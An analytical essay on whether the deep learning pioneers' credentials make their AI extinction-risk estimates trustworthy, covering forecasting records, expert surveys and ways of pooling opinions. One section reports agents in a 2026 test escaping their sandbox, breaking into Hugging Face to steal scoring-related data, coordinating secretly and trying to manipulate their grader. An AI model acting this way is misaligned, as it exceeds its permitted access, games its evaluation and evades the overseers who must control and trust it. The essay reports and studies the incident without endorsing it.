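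LeCun made a broader claim in March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He said that intelligent behaviour requires an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning, and that language models had none of these except in a very primitive form. This was a defensible description of the models of early 2024, but as a forecast of language models' limits, it soon proved wrong about reasoning and planning. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and by late 2026 agents could plan and finish a day's skilled work. He has a better case on memory, since most agents still depend on notes and files to remember what they did last week.

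His theory may still hold if modern agents are more than plain next-word predictors, but that doesn't make his forecast right, because he had expected developers to need a different architecture.

At Davos in January 2025, LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models of the current kind as the central component of an AI system. Nearly two years later, developers were still building the leading agents around these models. His prediction could still come true by January 2030, since a new architecture could spread quickly if it worked.

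### Bengio's estimates

Bengio has made fewer testable predictions. He told the US Senate in July 2023 that researchers, himself included, had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. That estimate is so wide that almost nothing could have contradicted it. Later in 2023 he gave a range of 5 to 20 years for superhuman AI, which is much more useful because it could be proved wrong.

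ChatGPT surprised Hinton and, by his own account, Bengio. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* counts their failure to foresee the recent acceleration against them, but adds that almost everyone else failed too, so the failure is also a reason to trust other forecasters less.

Both men changed their estimates in public when the evidence changed, which good forecasters do often. But nobody can check whether they changed them by the right amount until the forecast period is well under way. Moving from "decades or centuries" to "5 to 20 years" is a very large revision, and a person who has just been surprised by fast progress may overcorrect.

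### The early bet on neural networks

The pioneers' admirers can point to a much bigger prediction that came true. When the three men started out, most AI researchers were writing programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. The pioneers thought networks that learned from examples would do better, and they kept working on them through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* argues that they deserve extra trust because their prediction was accurate. It suggests placing less trust in people who backed other methods, whether they worry about AI, like Judea Pearl, or don't, like Melanie Mitchell. Pearl has a Turing Award too, so by this argument the prize matters less than having backed the method that succeeded.

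The bet is evidence of good judgement, but we hear about it because it succeeded. Other researchers spent their careers on unpopular methods that never worked, and they get little attention. Suppose that 5% of researchers have unusual foresight and choose the winning method half the time, while everyone else chooses it 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 researchers, 25 with foresight and 95 without it would back the winner. A researcher who backed it would therefore have a 25 in 120 chance, or 21%, of having unusual foresight. That is about four times the chance for a researcher picked at random, but 95 of the 120 would have been right by luck.

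These numbers are invented, and the pioneers not only chose the method but also did much of the work that made it succeed. But sticking with it for thirty years is closer to making one correct prediction than thirty.

The pioneers also needed computing power and data that other people supplied. The network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest ran on graphics chips designed for video games and learned from more than a million labelled photographs in Li's ImageNet collection. Hinton has said in lectures that in the 1980s the datasets were thousands of times too small and the computers millions of times too slow. This partly vindicates the pioneers, because it suggests that their method was sound and needed only more data and faster computers, but it also means that they could not have known when it would work. Someone who confidently predicted in 1986 that neural networks would reliably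 recognise photographs by 1996 would have been right about the method but would have had a poor Brier score because the date was wrong.

Backing the right learning method is also a different skill from predicting what the method will do to society. A researcher who trains a network finds out within days or weeks whether an idea works, and Hinton has had decades of such feedback, but none about extinction. Radiology was a fairly generous test of whether his judgement transfers, because it involved image recognition, which he understood as well as anyone, yet he still misjudged what would happen in hospitals.

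All three men made the same bet, so it can't help anyone choose between Hinton's and LeCun's views on extinction. The stubbornness that made them successful may even be a handicap on other questions. LeCun was right to ignore the majority about neural networks, but he has since ignored it about language models and has so far been mostly wrong.

### Tetlock's famous experts

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of forecasts about politics and economics from 284 experts over some twenty years. The average expert did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that current trends would continue. The experts the media consulted most were, if anything,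 less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

Tetlock's explanation is that journalists like experts who apply one big idea with great confidence, and these experts forecast worse than those who combine many ideas and hedge. If the media choose people for their confidence, and confident people are often overconfident, famous experts will be less accurate on average, even if fame itself doesn't make anyone a worse forecaster.

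Unlike Tetlock's experts, the pioneers became famous for scientific work before they gave many interviews. His experts also dealt mainly with politics, where fame may depend more on striking opinions. But journalists still choose which of a laureate's remarks to repeat. Hinton's figure of 10% to 20% has appeared in far more headlines than his statement that nobody knows how to make a good estimate.

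Tetlock later ran forecasting tournaments open to volunteers and called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". Most of them were not specialists in the subjects they forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tetlock and his colleagues then brought superforecasters and experts together to estimate threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes this tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams. Some teams mixed experts with superforecasters so that each group could try to persuade the other.

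Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, puts the median estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts' figure is about eight times as high, and months of structured debate hardly narrowed the gap.

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

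This is a weaker reason to prefer the experts' figure for extinction than it might seem. On climate technology, experts again expected more progress than superforecasters did, but were further from the truth. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect rapid progress in their own subjects, and AI happened to be the subject where it came. The four AI results also all stem from the rapid improvement of language models, so they count for less than four independent successes would.

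Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. These formulas had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly.

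The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical participant's by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between an average participant and one in the top sixth. On this evidence, the median estimate of a large and varied group deserves more trust than that of any single expert, including Hinton, Bengio or LeCun.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* compared the answers of computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons between these groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20. If understanding how neural networks learn gave people a distinctive view of where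 AI was heading, computer scientists should have differed more from economists.

The institute corrected an early version of its findings, in which it had reported that experts gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked them what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid. A forecaster could reasonably give different numbers for the two.

The panel has continued to underestimate what AI can do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's late 2025 survey, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 33% of the hardest problems in a programming test by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% almost as soon as the survey closed. One reader pointed out that 33% was only five of 15 problems and that earlier models had together solved three of them, so the advance was smaller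 than it sounds.

Something similar happened the next spring. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, with length measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert said 3.4 hours. In May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

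Older evidence is slightly more favorable to AI researchers. Machine learning researchers who answered a 2016 survey had a Brier score of 0.21 on the milestones later checked in a Rethink Priorities blog post, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

In the spring 2026 survey, the panel's median date for AI that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work was 2050. The panel has underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks, so this date may be too late as well. But AI can do well on a test without taking over a profession, as Hinton found with radiology, so we can't infer from the panel's mistakes about programming tests how far to move the date.

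In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. "Rapid" meant AI that could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These estimates include disasters that would fall far short of extinction.

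### Why a good record can't validate an extinction estimate

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of human extinction by 2036 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.01 and 0.0001. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. The lower estimate therefore gets the better score whenever anyone can check, even if the higher one was more sensible.

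Ten years without a catastrophe would also be weak evidence against the higher estimate. The first forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99%, so the likelihood ratio is only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. A listener who trusted the two equally in 2026 would shift only to 52% for the second and 48% for the first.

An alternative is to trust the extinction forecasts of people who predict smaller things well. The organisers of the 2022 tournament tested this using the 38 questions that had been answered. They divided participants into four groups by accuracy and found practically no relation between accuracy and how much risk participants expected from AI or anything else. The test was limited because most participants were skilled forecasters with similar scores, and because questions such as the price of hydrogen have little to do with extinction. More answers are due in 2030.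 Forecasting programs raise the same problem. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to unusual ones.

The pioneers could make their disagreement easier to test by forecasting the same near-term events. Bengio and LeCun, who drew opposite lessons from the Hugging Face break-in, could each state the probability that AI agents will break out of a major company's sandbox again before 2029 and damage another organisation's systems. If Bengio said 80%, LeCun said 20% and it happened, Bengio's Brier score would be 0.04 and LeCun's 0.64, where lower is better. A dozen such questions would help listeners judge which man better understands AI agents, but would not show that either could estimate the chance of extinction.

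## When equally credited pioneers disagree

Neither Bengio nor LeCun has published forecasts of that kind, so listeners have to weigh their opinions without such forecasts. Those opinions conflict, although all three pioneers won the same prize for the same work.

### What the shared prize can settle

Someone who trusts Hinton on extinction because of the award has the same reason to trust LeCun, so the award is no help in deciding which of them to believe. But listeners also know other things about the three men, and some of those might favour one side.

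Hinton and Bengio are worried about AI risk, and LeCun is not. In a random sample of three eminent AI researchers, exactly two would be worried 44% of the time if two-thirds of all such researchers were worried, and 22% of the time if only one-third were. If the three pioneers were such a sample, their split would therefore favour a worried majority by two to one. That is weak evidence, and it is weaker still because Hinton and Bengio's reasons overlap. It is also evidence only about what researchers think, which a survey of thousands can measure far better.

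The three pioneers have not studied AI risk equally, and that is a better reason to prefer one side. Bengio has turned most of his research towards AI safety and has chaired two editions of a report that had to describe opposing views fairly. LeCun has argued against the idea of instrumental goals since 2019, but mostly in interviews, short articles and social media posts. Hinton often talks about the danger but has published little research on it.

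Bengio's recent work on AI risk is a reason to favour his view over LeCun's, but a weaker one than it seems, because people who already find the danger plausible are the most likely to study it. A listener who sides with Bengio for this reason is relying on that work rather than on his prize.

### Conciliatory and steadfast answers

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a well-known example from David Christensen (2007), two friends who are equally reliable at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates that each person owes $43, and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less confident, since neither has any reason, apart from the disputed sum itself, to think the other made the mistake. In the strongest form of this view, known as the conciliatory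 position, each friend should give the other's answer as much weight as their own.

Thomas Kelly (2005) defended the opposing, steadfast position. Kelly argues that if one friend did the sum correctly, the bill supports her answer of $43, and the other friend's mistake doesn't change that. Someone who has reasoned well may therefore keep her conclusion. The difficulty is that the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure of having reasoned well.

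Even Christensen allows an exception to splitting the difference when the friend announces that each share is $450, more than the whole bill. LeCun seems to regard predictions of extinction in roughly this way. He told an audience in Seoul in October 2026 that AI taking over the world was science fiction, according to the Korean news site iNews24. But anyone can see that the $450 answer is absurd by checking it against the total on the bill, and there is no comparable check on a prediction of extinction.

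Adam Elga (2007), who defends conciliation, points out that real disagreements seldom resemble the restaurant case. People who disagree about abortion usually also disagree about a cluster of related moral questions. Each side therefore thinks the other has been wrong repeatedly and doesn't accept it as a peer. Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether chatbots understand what they say, whether language models can reach human level and whether capable machines will seek control, so each can reject the other as a peer for the same reason.

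But if that were enough, anyone could dismiss an opponent for disagreeing often. To avoid this, Christensen proposes judging the other person on grounds independent of the dispute. The pioneers' past forecasts are one such ground, and neither Hinton, on radiologists, nor LeCun, on language models, has forecast well enough to justify ignoring the other.

These arguments are about what Hinton and LeCun should think of each other. A television viewer who has never studied AI isn't their peer and may have no opinion of her own, so she has to work out how to combine theirs.

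### How to combine two estimates

The midpoint of Hinton's public range of 10% to 20% is 15%. If an invented figure of 0.01% stands for LeCun's lack of worry, the simple average of the two is about 7.5%.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 15% is odds of 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and 0.01% is odds of about 0.0001. The square root of their product, √(0.176 × 0.0001), is about 0.0042, or a probability of about 0.4%. This is one-eighteenth of the plain average, although both methods give the two men equal weight.

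| Estimates | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 15% and 0.01% | 7.5% | 0.42% |
| 15% and 0.0001% | 7.5% | 0.042% |
| 15% and 1% | 8% | 4.1% |
| 15%, 15% and 0.01% | 10% | 1.4% |

The plain average suits a listener who thinks one of the two men has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. She has a 50% chance of living in a world where the risk is 15%. The other world adds almost nothing to her estimate, so it hardly matters whether LeCun puts the risk at one in ten thousand or one in a million.

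With the geometric mean, that change cuts the pooled probability by a factor of ten. The method treats each tenfold reduction in LeCun's estimate as if it reflected additional knowledge. One very confident person can therefore almost overrule everyone else, and if "not at all" meant a probability of exactly zero, the pooled probability would be zero however many people disagreed.

The geometric mean does handle new evidence more consistently than the plain average. Suppose some news is three times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't. A listener who uses the geometric mean gets the same result whether she pools the estimates before or after updating on the news. With the plain average, she gets 19.6% if she pools first and 17.3% if she pools afterwards. Ville Satopää and colleagues (2014) also found that methods based on averaging the logarithms of the odds beat the plain average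 in a forecasting tournament. That tournament covered ordinary political questions, though, whose answers the organisers could score.

Most of the gap between the two methods comes from LeCun's estimate of 0.01%. That estimate is reasonable only if he would be wrong about once in ten thousand such judgements. He was just as sure that no text-trained model would learn what happens to an object on a moving table. If a listener therefore treats his 0.01% as 1%, the two methods give 8% and 4.1%, only a factor of two apart. How far to trust an expert's extreme confidence matters more here than how many experts are on each side.

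### Two readings of the Hugging Face break-in

Hinton's and LeCun's overall estimates are too remote from experience to compare piece by piece, but all three pioneers have commented on the AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September that agents had acted "against instructions". About a week later, Forlini quoted LeCun as saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do".

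*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) describes what the agents did in July, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. OpenAI had put them in an isolated environment with limited access to one internal service, from which they could download approved programs. The agents discovered that this service had a flaw nobody had known about. By exploiting it, they got into more of OpenAI's systems and then onto the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might have material related to the test, broke in and took information that raised their scores.

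LeCun and Bengio may have different instructions in mind. The agents pursued the high score OpenAI had asked for but ignored the limits it had set on how to achieve it. Whether they obeyed depends on whether those limits count as part of the request. When Booth wrote, OpenAI hadn't published the prompt, so outsiders couldn't check whether it stated the limits.

LeCun has good evidence that the engineering was poor. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that one connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect such systems from the internet. An OpenAI employee also said the company didn't by default monitor models under evaluation, although it monitored those doing ordinary internal work. 董 reports that Aidan Gomez, the head of the AI company Cohere,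 also blamed weak container security rather than any inherent drive towards autonomy.

But the poor security that let the agents out doesn't explain why they tried to leave. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI found that thousands of agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents kept coordinating after they had found the answers. They studied the system that would score them and tried to manipulate it, because it might catch them cheating. She compared them to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so they can swap it.

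The investigators had so much material that they relied on AI agents to read it. One of these agents had taken part in the break-in, and the investigators couldn't confirm that it had been honest with them. OpenAI has moved towards Bengio's reading. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company says it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded that models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

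LeCun and Bengio can both be right about July, because a break-in needs a hole in the sandbox and an agent that looks for one. They disagree about what will happen next, partly over the technical question of whether containment can improve as fast as agents' capabilities. If each run of an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sandbox ten times as secure reduces this to about 10%. If the next generation of agents is ten times as good at finding holes, the chance returns to 63%.

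Cotra expects roughly this pattern and called relying on sandboxes alone a "losing battle". LeCun could answer that a physical air gap is far more than ten times as secure as the sandbox OpenAI used. That is true for a test, but customers buy agents to work on the internet, which an air gap would prevent.

The other technical question is whether better training can stop agents from wanting to escape, in Bengio's loose sense of "wanting". Bengio thinks it can, if developers change the principles on which they train their most advanced models. Hinton similarly told the BBC that developers must work out how to make an AI that doesn't want to eliminate people, since it would have countless ways to do so. LeCun thinks developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. Researchers could test these views by putting successive models in a sealed environment with fake exits and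 counting their attempts to escape. Attempts are more informative than successes because success also depends on the quality of the sandbox.

In Seoul, LeCun gave two further reasons for calm. He said that today's AI only reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development, and that progress comes gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful AI will suddenly appear. The software exception is large here, because breaking into computers is software work. His claim about gradual progress puts him in technical disagreement with Hinton and Bengio, who warned in September of a possible intelligence explosion.

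The rest of the dispute is a nontechnical one about whether companies will pay for better containment while they race one another. The answer depends on managers, investors and laws. An expert who blames bad engineering gives a reason for reassurance only if the engineering is going to improve.

### Money, employers and temperament

LeCun told Forlini that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push". He meant effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that gives high priority to catastrophic risks from AI. All three pioneers also have their own interests.

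When Hinton left Google in 2023 after ten years there, Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of its AI ethics team, complained that he hadn't spoken out while he had power at the company, according to Fortune. Fortune also mentions that he had invested in Cohere, whose head, Gomez, considers talk of AI-caused extinction unproductive. If that investment influenced Hinton, it should have made his warnings milder.

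From 2013 until late 2025, LeCun worked for Meta, which wanted light regulation and freedom to release open models. But he called language models a dead end while Meta was spending heavily on them, so he was not simply repeating his employer's position. Former employees told Fortune (2025) that the long-term research laboratory he had founded at Meta was "dying a slow death" as the company favoured commercial teams. Constantin reports that LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, builds world models for industry. It raised about $1 billion in early 2026 and will benefit if customers believe that language models are reaching their limits and if governments don't restrict AI research.

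Bengio is the only one of the three who never took a job with a large technology company. But his non-profit, LawZero, depends on funding from people who think AI is dangerous. *"Godfather" of AI calls out latest models for lying to users* lists early donors who gave nearly $30 million, including Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports a further 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany. LawZero would struggle to raise such sums if Bengio said the risk was negligible.

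Donors also like solvable problems. In January 2026, Bengio told Fortune that his new research had improved his outlook on AI safety "by a big margin". He may well be right, but he was assessing a remedy that his organisation is developing. Listeners should discount his optimism much as they would LeCun's enthusiasm for world models.

One way to test whether a financial interest produced an opinion is to check which came first. Hinton became alarmed while Google was still paying him. Bengio gave his warnings in 2023, two years before he founded LawZero. LeCun has dismissed the danger since at least 2019, but he has worked throughout that time for companies that benefit from the dismissal, so the order of events doesn't show whether his employment influenced his view. By this test, Hinton and Bengio are slightly more independent of financial interest than LeCun.

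Hinton, Bengio and LeCun each have a reputational stake in their views on AI risk. Hinton's warnings have led to a meeting with 27 heads of government. LeCun is more interesting to journalists as the one who disagrees than he would be as a third worried "godfather of AI". Any of the three would now find it embarrassing to change his mind, although Hinton and Bengio have already done so once.

Fisher and Severini report that Hinton attributes the disagreement to temperament. Bengio made a similar comparison in May 2023, when he told the Associated Press that Hinton is "kind of a pessimistic person" and that he himself is more of an optimist. But in the same interview, Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. If an optimist and a pessimist can both find the danger serious, temperament can't be the whole explanation. It may have more effect on whether a person thinks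 the danger can be overcome.

### What the wider field thinks

In a large group, pessimists and optimists should partly balance out, although a field that people enter because AI excites them may contain too many optimists. The largest survey to ask AI researchers for a probability of extinction is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), by the research group AI Impacts. The survey, conducted in late 2023, received answers from 2,778 people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, about 15% of those contacted.

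The researchers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so the answers also cover futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. They put three versions of the question to different, randomly chosen groups.

| Cause and period | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
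| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%. A journalist can truthfully report either number, but the mean makes the field sound about three times as worried as the median does.

The wording of the questions also affected the answers. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to disaster, so the third question should have had an answer no higher than the first. Its median was twice as high, perhaps because naming a cause makes a disaster easier to imagine. The effect was even larger when Grace and colleagues asked about timing. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave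 2116 as the date. People whose answers change this much with the wording probably don't have precise probabilities in mind.

Even so, the pioneers' estimates can be compared with the survey responses. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Hinton's 10% to 20% is therefore on the high side but far from unusual. LeCun's near-zero estimate is well below the median, although many researchers also gave low figures. Still, about 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

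Survey respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by revealing little about the questions in their invitations. Most respondents had not specialised in AI risk, and Field's later survey found that many AI researchers barely know the main arguments about it.

LeCun's view of the limits of language models is more widely shared. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AI with general human-level abilities. They answered before the advances of 2026 and might be less sure now. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel answered a different question from Grace and colleagues' respondents, but also took AI risk more seriously than LeCun does.

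### Does dismissing a risk require more certainty?

Some philosophers think Hinton and LeCun shouldn't have to meet the same standard of proof. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts instead let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both cases, the side whose mistake would be worse has to be more certain.

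Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at the company that made its booster rockets had warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its own engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

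Boisjoly had helped to design the part that failed, so his was an unusually strong case of a maker warning about his own work. Price admits that the link between maker and danger is less direct for AI, because the machines people fear don't exist yet. But his argument doesn't need a strong link, because he puts the burden on those who dismiss the risk, even if they are experts too, to ask how likely they are to be wrong.

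The burden is heavy. Price suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit on acceptable risk. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction equals 800 expected deaths. The 0.01% chance used above to represent LeCun's view equals 800,000 expected deaths, a thousand times Price's limit. A person could agree with LeCun that extinction is very improbable and still conclude that governments should work to prevent it.

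But Price's principle lowers only the probability of extinction at which people should act. It gives no reason to think extinction is more likely, so someone who raises her estimate from 1% to 10% because of it has misunderstood it.

The best-known objection is that the principle rewards exaggeration. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill trillions of people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe him, but if you only weigh the probability against the stakes, he can always outweigh your doubt by adding more victims. By the same reasoning, anyone with a dire enough story could stop any new technology.

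Price calls this a reasonable point and gives two answers. In practice people have to rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, which excludes the mugger, and the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are "very far from tiny". Both answers bring back the problem his argument seemed to avoid, because the high probabilities come from people like Hinton, and the listener wanted to know whether to believe Hinton's figure. The survey of 2,778 researchers supports Price more firmly than any single pioneer can, although its respondents were also guessing.

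The principle also gives no clear answer when precautions cause harm. Suppose a ban on some kind of AI research would reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10 million, saving 800 expected lives, but would delay a medicine that could have saved 10,000. LeCun also fears that a few companies will control what everyone reads, and strict rules could make that more likely. Price's argument is therefore much stronger for precautions with few downsides, such as monitoring agents during tests, than for stopping research.

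LeCun made his own aviation comparison in Seoul, saying that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building a jet. Aircraft makers must satisfy regulators before selling a plane, and airlines must report serious accidents. According to Booth, OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, because the laws in California and New York apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. LeCun also wants governments to regulate products and leave research alone, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

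## Priority disputes as challenges to standing

Some critics question whether the three pioneers deserve the credit that made them famous. The most persistent is Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist. He and his student Sepp Hochreiter developed LSTM, a kind of neural network that Google and Apple used for translation and speech before the methods behind ChatGPT replaced it. He accuses all three men of republishing other people's work. If he is right, they did not originate the technique, or at least not all of it, but it is less clear that this should change anyone's view of extinction risk.

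### What the critics dispute

Schmidhuber argued against the 2024 Nobel Prize on a mailing list in March 2025, in reply to *IAIFI Research Panel* (Bradford, 2025), which had announced a discussion of the award. He wrote that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa had trained deep networks in Ukraine in 1965, and that Seppo Linnainmaa had published backpropagation in Finland in 1970. Shun-Ichi Amari published what is now called the Hopfield network in Japan in 1972, ten years before Hopfield did. Schmidhuber calls the award "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism" because, he says, Hopfield and Hinton republished such methods without citing the originals.

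He concedes that the first omissions may have been innocent, since scientists often rediscover things. But he thinks a scientist who learns of an earlier inventor must publish a correction and credit that person from then on. In his view, the omissions became deliberate when the winners also left the earlier work out of their later surveys. He makes the same complaint about Bengio and LeCun. He told 田 (2024), in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, that the three had broken the ethics code of the association that gives the Turing Award, and that he guessed they "should be stripped of their awards".

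People who had not disputed the Turing Award also objected to the Nobel Prize. In *Two Nobel Prizes for AI, and Two Paths Forward*, Marcus complained that the committee seemed to have honoured Hinton for inventing backpropagation, which he did not invent. Marcus quoted the neuroscientist Stephen Grossberg, who credits Paul Werbos's 1974 doctoral thesis and thinks Werbos's only failing was in marketing. In *The Nobel Prizes in Physics to Hopfield and Hinton*, Grossberg objected that Hopfield and Hinton had won for models they "did not discover".

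Marcus seems to have misread the award. The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) opens with the official reason for the prize, which refers to discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning and doesn't mention backpropagation. Even Schmidhuber acknowledges that the committee gave the prize for other work and correctly credited Linnainmaa and Werbos with backpropagation. He objects that it mentioned Amari only briefly and left out Ivakhnenko.

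### Hinton's replies

Hinton also won the Honda Prize in 2019, and its organisers listed backpropagation among his creations. Schmidhuber protested, and Hinton replied on Reddit. "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," he wrote, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn’t Invent Backpropagation*. He said that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields, and that he and his colleagues had failed to cite them because they didn't know the history. He added that he had spent a lot of time correcting journalists, and called his a rare case of an academic who feels he has received too much credit.

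Hinton describes his main contribution as showing that backpropagation can learn distributed representations, in which a network stores a concept as a pattern of many numbers. His family-tree network learned such patterns for people and their relatives.

Hinton and Schmidhuber disagree mainly about what Hinton owed the earlier inventors of backpropagation once he had heard of them, and hardly at all about who invented it. A comment on Reddit doesn't correct a survey article. Hinton also accused Schmidhuber of using several aliases on Wikipedia to make it look as if other people agreed with him. Schmidhuber replied that this was a personal attack and that Hinton had not challenged his facts.

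### Who has used the disputes against the warnings?

Schmidhuber's complaints are much older than the warnings. In 2015 he responded to a review article by the three pioneers with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, and in 2022 he announced a point-by-point critique of the Turing Award in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning*. Hinton didn't leave Google until 2023, so Schmidhuber can't have started the dispute to discredit him on AI risk. Schmidhuber was still complaining about missing citations in June 2026, when akmaier's *Five Months in Munich* assessed his latest claims about work he published in 1991.

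Others who dispute the credit generally do not challenge the warnings. Marcus used his article on the Nobel Prize to argue for a different kind of AI research, and he shares much of Hinton's concern about risk. Grossberg calls backpropagation untrustworthy, which is, if anything, a reason for more caution with systems trained by it. Wadhwa (2024), in *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*, wants more recognition for Werbos and Amari but thinks Hinton deserved his prize, because refining an idea matters more than having it first.

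It is hard to find anyone who explicitly dismisses the warnings because somebody else invented the technology. Kyunghyun Cho, who introduced attention with Bengio and Bahdanau, comes nearest. In 2023 he told VentureBeat that he had immense respect for all three pioneers but disliked the "hero scientist narrative" around Hinton and Bengio. He said machine learning had always been a collective effort by thousands of people. He also suspected a motive behind that year's open letters, which he said always listed Hinton and Bengio first.

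Cho objected to the idea that a field with thousands of contributors has a few fathers whose opinions count for more. He didn't claim that anyone had beaten Hinton or Bengio to an invention. His objection is a good reason to listen to more people, but it doesn't suggest that Hinton and Bengio are mistaken. His other objection, which has more to do with their warnings, was that estimating how likely future events are, and how bad each would be, always involves subjective judgement. He applied this to himself too, saying that he doesn't usually tell people how large he thinks the risk is because his "authority is not well-calibrated."

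Prominent opponents of the warnings have mostly attacked something other than credit. In 2023 Andrew Ng, a well-known machine learning researcher, accused large technology companies of "lying" about some risks to shut down competition, and VentureBeat reported that LeCun joined in by praising his employer, Meta, for not doing so. Constantin reports that Huang said of Hinton on a New York Times podcast in September 2026, "All of his predictions have been wrong."

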